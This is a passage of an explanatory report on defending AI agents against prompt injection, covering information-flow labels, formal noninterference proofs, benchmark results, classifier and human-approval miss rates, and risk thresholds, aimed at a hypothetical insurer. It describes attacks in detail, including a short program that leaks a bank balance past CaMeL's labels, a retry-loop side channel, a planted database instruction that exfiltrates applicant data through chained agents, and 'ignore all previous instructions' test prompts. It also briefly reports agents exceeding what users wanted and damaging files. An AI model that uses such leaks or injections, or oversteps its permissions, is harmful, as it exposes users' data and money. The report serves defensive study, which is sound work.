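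FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21. Those attacks still worked because the model could open a variable and read the text inside. With the policy checks switched on, no injection succeeded.

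### Simpler designs

Many assistants can do without a label on every value. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to achieve this:

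| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A wrong choice from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | False content in a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
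| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads it without tools | A false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools, as in CaMeL | False content in a planned step |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence on the action chosen before the deletion |

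The action selector would suit a customer chatbot that only points people to the right page. It could send a customer a link to the password settings or to the latest order, and instructions hidden in the order could not affect it, because the model never reads the order. Context minimisation guards against a malicious customer. If the customer asks for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the request before the model presents the results.

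If the insurer used map-reduce for refunds, each claims email could affect only its own claim. A claimant could still get a false claim classified as valid by lying in the email, but they can attempt the same fraud with a forged receipt and no AI.

### Noninterference

Labels protect data only if the system passes them on correctly, and there are many ways to make a mistake. To prove that there are none, one needs an exact definition of a leak. The standard one is noninterference. Take an observer, such as a fraudster who can see only the emails that reach him. Two starting states s and s′ are equivalent for that observer if they differ only in data that he may not see. The system satisfies noninterference if

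s ~ s′ implies that view(s) = view(s′)

where view(s) is everything the observer sees when the system starts from s. If Mrs Patel's balance changes and nothing else does, the fraudster must see exactly the same emails. Language models are random, so for them the definition compares the probabilities of what he might see. The same definition works for integrity: if only the untrusted inputs change, the trusted outputs must stay the same.

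Noninterference is stricter than a ban on copying secrets. It also rules out a program that emails "hello" to the fraudster only when Mrs Patel's balance is over £10,000. The email contains no secret, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove only a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct copying but not leaks through the agent's choice of which tools to call. They argue that full noninterference would stop an agent from making almost any outward call after reading a secret.

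CaMeL blocks the simple "hello" program, because it also tracks secrets that influence which branch a program takes. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that a slightly longer program gets round it. It works like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("fraudster", "rich!")
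```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and CaMeL labels `tmp` as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The fraudster can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives. Researchers have known this trick since 1974, but CaMeL's developers missed it even though they had built the system with care.

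CaMeL can also leak information outside its interpreter. When a policy blocks a plan, an ordinary Python loop prompts the model for another attempt, and nothing tracks information through that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can make the loop run many times can extract the whole secret bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to rule out such errors. Each value has a label, and each step of a program passes the labels on. The interpreter stops any run that tries to change the public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Their main theorem, proved in Lean, is that every program in the language, including any that a language model writes and runs during a run, satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof covers the interpreter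 that actually calls the model.

The theorem's one exception is that an attacker may learn something from whether a program finishes, since the interpreter may have stopped it because of a secret. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on this leak. The gap between what an observer sees from two equivalent starting states, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the gap is at most 0.02.

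Useful agents sometimes have to break the rule on purpose. The insurer may want to use an email's category, such as "complaint" or "new claim", to decide who handles it. The language's *endorse* instruction allows this by relabelling an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot leak secrets, whatever the attacker writes, but it does not show that the endorsed value is correct. The theorems also assume that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. They model those tools as functions inside the language, so the proofs do not cover an external service such as a real bank's payment system.

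### Security relative to an agent that ignores attacks

An agent can also violate noninterference by doing what its user wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant violates noninterference when it follows this instruction, because a stranger can obtain the calendar by requesting a meeting.

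Dongol's November 2026 paper therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same runtime monitor (the program that allows or denies each tool call), but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to distinguish only those values of the user's data that he could also distinguish using the reference agent. Under this definition, an injection that extracts a password reset code is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send one, but an injection that extracts Alice's calendar is not, because an honest meeting request would also have revealed it.

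A fence is a rule that takes tools away from an agent. The main result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Timing is essential, as one of Dongol's examples shows. The agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, so an injected instruction has time to send the secret.

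The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that whether the model follows an injection does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. Dongol also proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Two of the examples concern human approval, which the insurer also relies on. In one, Alice approves the use of the sending tool, and an injected message uses up her approval before her own reply goes out. In the other, she approves the exact message, so the injection can send nothing else. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the secret equals the approved reply. The insurer should likewise tie each approval to a specific payee and amount, because a general permission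 to issue one refund could be used for the wrong refund.

Relative security has two gaps. A monitor that denies every call satisfies it, so developers must test separately whether the agent still does its work. The definition also covers only leaks, so it excludes an injection that makes the assistant pay out money without revealing anything. Relative security could therefore help the insurer with its record property but not with its refund property.

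### The cost in completed tasks

All these designs make agents less useful, and published figures for the loss vary widely. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes it more expensive to run.

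The FIDES experiments found a larger loss. Costa and colleagues measured the following completion rates with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacks:

| Setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average completion rate over the four settings falls from 84% to 42% when the checks apply to an ordinary agent, and FIDES recovers only 8 points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the checked ordinary agent by 16 points. In travel, its completion rate rose from 41% to 68% because o1 handled the variables better. Part of the loss in completed tasks may therefore shrink as models improve, but part will remain because the policies are meant to block some of the tasks. Many banking tasks ask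 the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against prompt injection is designed to prevent.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the attempts without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. Their own agent, Randori, which runs inside the LLMbda calculus with enforcement always on, completed 75%. These figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way, so Randori may be no better than CaMeL without policies, but it does appear to be better than CaMeL with them.

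Randori gets much of this advantage by endorsing data, which means the plan can relabel an untrusted value as trusted when a task needs it. Without this ability, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

AgentDojo also suits systems that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which covers shopping, software projects and daily life, require this. For example, an agent may have to fetch a login code from an email halfway through a purchase, or follow a helpful instruction on a web page. They tested CaMeL and two systems that are more flexible: Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that it can update during the task, and DRIFT, which makes a plan but can approve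 departures from it.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks: GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Range of attack success rates across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 11.9–37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 0–1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8–3.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its fixed plan, which can't accommodate steps that the agent discovers only as it works. The test was unfavorable to CaMeL because the benchmark contains none of the predictable tasks that it handles well, and the three models used are old by the standards of late 2026. But a stronger model would not fix the problem, because it comes from CaMeL's design.

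An organisation should therefore look at its own tasks before relying on either benchmark. Most of the insurer's refunds probably follow a standard procedure that a planner could write down in advance, so AgentDojo is the better guide for them. Asking the staff assistant to sort out whatever is in the inbox is closer to the tasks in AgentDyn.

### What the proofs leave open

The most basic remaining gap is false content that arrives through a permitted flow. Randori failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when both arrive by the same route. With endorsement switched off, Randori's labels blocked the attack, but they would have blocked a genuine bill too. The same case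 arose with CaMeL, whose threat model excludes it.

Some information leaks through side channels, indirect signals such as timing, the order of tool calls or the number of retries. Explicit secrecy permits some of these leaks by definition. Noninterference rules out more of them, but only where the mathematical model includes the signal. For example, even with a proof about the content of emails, an observer could still learn something from how long the assistant took to reply.

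The initial labels also have to be correct. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so if a claims handler pastes in a paragraph from a customer's email, that text enters the system as a trusted instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation* adds that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted by default would be safer, but it would interrupt more tasks.

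Even with correct labels, the guarantee is only as good as the policy that sets which data may reach each tool, and somebody has to write that policy. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of prompt injection defences, left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that policies are a burden to write and maintain, and that users who face constant requests for approval may start to approve everything. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through, so he is nervous about any system that leaves them to ordinary users.

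Developers may also relax a system after proving something about it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each tool call immediately before it runs. The paper proves that the system's certified version keeps untrusted data and secrets away from unsafe actions, as long as the data follows routes that the system records. But all the experiments used a different configuration. To keep the agent useful, this configuration can restore an authorised call that the certified version would have blocked, or repair a call without checking it again. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and reduced task completion by at most three points. These measured results are good, but the proof does not cover the configuration that produced them. A buyer should ask which version the supplier will install.

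Connecting several secure agents can create a further security gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that reads a database, one that sends notifications, and an orchestrator that assigns their tasks. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The orchestrator never read the planted text, but it pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and included the extra email in its plan.

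The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. Under mild assumptions, any system of several such agents provably has this flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data. The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the risk of protecting agents separately, because an attacker who knows about the weak point can aim every attempt at it.

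The same concern applies to most of the attack figures above, because the developers tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation* put Progent through a harder test, using an attack written by people who knew how the defence worked. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs. The tailored attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, so knowing how the defence worked did not help.

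This is mildly encouraging, because an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, which is probably harder than finding words that get past a filter. But the experiment covered only one defence, one weak model and one handwritten attack template. The researchers did not try attacks that a computer optimises using the model's internal workings, and they regard the wider question as open. The 4.2% figure is also not close to a guarantee. Progent's checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the rules they enforce, and a badly chosen rule can let an attack through every time.

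### Proven bounds on uncertain checks

The policies described so far depend on facts that a program can establish with certainty, such as where a value came from. The insurer's confidentiality property often depends instead on a judgement, such as whether a message contains a trade secret, for which a classifier can give only a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for combining such probabilities into a proven upper bound.

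In one example, an agent is about to send an outside service material based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains sensitive information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that checks each message separately and blocks anything above 50% would let both through. Yet the chance that at least one is sensitive may be well above 50%. It is about 59% (1 − 0.55 × 0.75) if the two are independent, and 70% (45% + 25%) if they are never both sensitive.

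The method takes the worst case over all possible relationships between the messages, so it uses 70% here and blocks the action. It therefore does not assume independence, an assumption that can make a calculation about two detectors badly wrong. For longer chains of actions, computing the exact worst case takes too long, so the method uses a faster calculation whose answer may be too high but is never too low. An overestimate blocks some harmless actions but does not let a dangerous one through.

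The inputs to this calculation come from tests. To estimate the failure rate of a tool that removes personal details from documents, an engineer runs it on documents where the right answer is known. If it makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The method then carries that limit through the agent's later steps without understating the risk.

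The result is part guarantee and part mitigation, because the calculation is a proof but its conclusion holds only if the measured limits hold in use. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change how often the tools fail, either because the tools receive only trusted inputs or because they can withstand manipulation. This assumption is reasonable for a tool that checks documents the insurer's staff wrote in good faith, but much weaker for one that classifies claims emails, since an attacker can keep rewording an email until the classifier gets it wrong.

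## What a mitigation's measured failure rate shows

The insurer's confidentiality and accuracy properties will depend mostly on mitigations, and the value of its refund limit depends on how carefully people approve payments. The main evidence of how well a mitigation works is its measured failure rate, and the value of that evidence depends heavily on how the rate was measured.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting

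Microsoft groups its defences against prompt injection by whether they prevent an injection, detect one, or limit its impact. NIST groups defences mostly by the stage of a model's life at which they apply, such as training or deployment. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) extends NIST's scheme, based on a review of 88 studies. Microsoft's grouping is more useful to an organisation that buys its model, because the groups correspond to successive stages of an attack on the system. Each group can include deterministic defences, such as Copilot's block on images, but the examples below are probabilistic.

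Copilot uses spotlighting, the marking of outside text, to try to prevent prompt injections. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested it on 1,000 documents that each told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, replacing every space with a special character cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3%. Marking only the start and end of the document cut the rate by about half, and the team advised against using that version.

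Later tests found smaller effects, for example in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) and Pai's *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026).

| Test | Model | Attack success without marking | With marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hines and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 50% | 3% |
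| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o | 34% | 19% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 13% |
| Pai | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pai | Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 23% |

Part of the gap arises because *Tool Result Parsing* and Pai tested the weaker version, with markers only around the text. The attacks also differed. Pai's were written to look like ordinary professional commentary, such as a note in a financial report concluding that a fund's risk is low. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, a blunt command to ignore all previous instructions failed in all 90 attempts, even without marking. A tester who tried only that attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence. The apparent halving on Haiku, from 13 successes in 90 attempts to 6 in 90, could be chance.

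Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the programming agent Claude Code may run a command. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

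A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that blocks everything misses nothing. The classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks what the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In the *Tool Result Parsing* tests, a different detector cut the success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-120b from 26% to 4%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 62% to 39%.

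Human approval can limit the impact of an injection that has passed the other defences. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls it the last line of defence.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding task. Partway through each session, the agent requested approval for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

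Employees protecting their own company's data might do better than the testers, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of those commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people seem to review more carefully when the agent asks about something substantial.

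*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that in a task with several steps, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

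Even attentive reviewers may disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The paper also compares two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second is not necessarily safer, because each extra request makes the reviewer more likely to approve without reading.

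One remedy is to ask the user for confirmation less often and to handle the most dangerous actions differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

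The insurer should set its refund limit high enough that approvals stay fairly rare, and show the approver the original bill with each payment. It should also test the approvers as it would a classifier, by slipping known false claims into the queue and counting how many they catch.

### What a clean test establishes

A measured failure rate applies to inputs like those in the test. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of one set of violations but 46% of the injections in AgentDojo. If the insurer tests its customer assistant on a random sample of last year's claims emails, the result should hold for similar emails next month. It may not hold for a new type of policy or a new version of the model, and it is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle inputs chosen by an attacker.

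Random samples also contain few dangerous cases. OpenAI had this problem when it evaluated Auto-review, which decides whether its programming agent Codex may take an action, so it added artificial cases. These can show which dangers a reviewer misses, but not how often those dangers arise in real use.

Suppose the insurer tests 3,000 randomly chosen emails and finds no failures. The true failure rate need not be zero, but it is unlikely to be high. Let p be the probability of failure on each email, and assume that the tests are independent. The probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% level, set this probability to 5%:

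(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of 3,000 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

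Such a bound can still allow many failures. If the customer assistant handles 200,000 emails a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 200 failures a year. The test also takes staff time. If a claims handler needs two minutes to check each answer, 3,000 answers take 100 hours.

Repeating a test adds less evidence than running a new one. Anthropic also reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its newest models in auto mode. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4% on each model's failure rate. If an attack that works once usually works every time, ten runs provide little more information than one, and the bound is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

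### Why tests cannot support one in a billion

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software such as flight control, which may be allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that reliable would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

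Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months. The insurer's assistant is not such a system. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per email, the insurer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which would cost £30 million at a penny each. The insurer would also have to find 3 billion different, realistic emails.

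Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. The earlier bound on the chance of guessing a 128-bit code could be far below one in a billion only because it came from the design, not from a test.

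### The arithmetic of layers

Combining several safeguards may get around this limit if they fail independently. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then all miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten independent safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, all fail with a probability of one in ten billion. The paper then raises the question of whether the techniques do fail independently.

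Suppose 5% of attacks defeat all three filters, perhaps because they are in Welsh and the filters were trained only on English examples. Each filter still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining ones. Even if the filters fail independently on those, the combined miss rate is 5.01%, which is 50 times the first estimate. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 5%.

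For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between two filters' misses on the same inputs. If each filter misses 10%, the share that both filters miss is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. Correlation therefore shrinks the benefit of a second filter, which adds nothing when ρ is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that estimates based on measuring each layer separately understated how often the full system failed.

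Two more sets of measurements show how large the effect can be. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked, such as deleting a live database. The safeguards included language models acting as judges and a list of 174 text patterns. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) ran detectors on 25,323 successful injections from a public contest. The last row of the table uses the counts from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

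| Safeguards | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges (Yang) | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge (Yang) | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Three injection detectors (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 39.6%, 23.9%, 11.9% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Classifier and human approver (Anthropic) | 11.0%, 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

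The two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as they would have if their failures were independent, while the number missed by both the text patterns and a judge was very close to what independence would predict. This suggests adding safeguards that work in different ways. Yang warns that the data do not establish independence, and only seven actions got past both the patterns and the judge. There was also no attacker adapting to the safeguards.

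A safeguard's performance alone is a poor guide to how much it will add to other safeguards. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, the patterns' own miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

In the contest data, two of the three detectors use the same method with different models, so some overlap in their misses is unsurprising. A language-model judge caught 99.4% of the attacks by itself, and all four detectors together caught 99.8%. The other three detectors caught about two-thirds of the attacks the judge missed, which is a worthwhile gain, but the joint miss rate would have been below 0.01% if the detectors' misses were independent.

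The human approvers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If the insurer put a tired approver behind a classifier like this one, about 95% of the classifier's misses would still get through.

Correlated failures were a problem in software long before language models. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-written code: a majority vote among five models' programs gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem.

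### When a measured mitigation is safer than a proof

A mitigation with a well-measured failure rate can be safer than a safeguard proven to meet the wrong specification. Suppose that, without any safeguard, 200 of the staff assistant's next 10,000 answers would disclose confidential information, 10 by copying a long passage and 190 by paraphrasing one. A filter that provably blocks every copied passage would stop 10 disclosures and leave 190, because the proof doesn't cover paraphrasing. A classifier that misses 10% of each kind would leave 20, and using both would leave 19.

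Yang's text patterns, for example, are deterministic and block exactly what they match, but they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set of cases they were not designed to cover, mostly involving cloud and infrastructure systems. A proof that the program applied every pattern correctly would not have changed the number of dangerous actions they missed.

The case for the mitigation is good when testers have measured the outcome that matters, on inputs like those in use, and the organisation can tolerate a failure rate high enough for tests to confirm. Staff answers about office procedures could meet those conditions. The record property, whose specification is close to what customers actually want, does not meet them, because a fraudster can choose the inputs and a bound of 1 in 1,000 would allow 200 disclosures in 200,000 look-ups.

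Measuring a failure rate also requires a specification, because somebody has to decide which test results count as failures. The reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* often disagreed about what was risky. If the insurer's testers do not count a paraphrase as a disclosure, their classifier can get a perfect score even while the assistant is paraphrasing secrets.

The insurer can also test a property it has already proved, in case one of the proof's assumptions is false. Its testers could log in as one invented customer and try to get another's details by every route the assistant offers.

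## What makes a remaining risk acceptable

If testers find that one answer in 1,000 discloses something private, somebody still has to decide whether that rate is low enough for the insurer to go ahead. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear power stations have made such decisions for decades. They use several methods, which can lead to different decisions about the same system.

### What "safe" means

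ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product can therefore still injure people, if the injuries are rare or mild enough. Because the public often takes "safe" to mean free of all risk, the guide recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by calling a safety helmet a protective helmet.

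The guide defines harm only as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. An organisation that applies these definitions to an AI assistant has to add other harms, such as the disclosure of someone's medical history.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition, which doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. Under the analysts' definition, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million is the same risk as a certain loss of £1,000, although only the first could bankrupt a small firm.

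ISO/IEC treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) calls a risk tolerable if society is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. Some people who bear the risk may still object to it.

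Acceptable risk here means residual risk that the responsible person or body has judged tolerable for a given use. Measurement cannot replace this judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how to do so.

### Fixed limits

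Suppose each of the customer assistant's 200 failures a year, one in every 1,000 answers, discloses someone else's private details and does £400 of harm on average. The guarantee on the look-up tool does not prevent this, because the details come from letters in the customer's own claim file, such as one that gives the other driver's home address. All these figures are invented.

One way to judge this risk is to compare it with a limit that somebody set in advance. HSE uses the following limits for a person's yearly risk of death from work activities:

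| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A risk between the two lines is tolerable only if the employer keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limits came from guidance on nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that the evaluation should be based on public opinion.

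HSE calls the figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident in 1999/2000. HSE may still act on a risk that is below the lower line. Gas incidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, but HSE took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which put their tenants at higher risk than the national average.

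In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure depends on how bad it would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft, at most about once in a billion flight hours.

The billion goes back to a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that failures in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that those systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways, and divided the total equally:

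10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, and the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Besides meeting the limit, a manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

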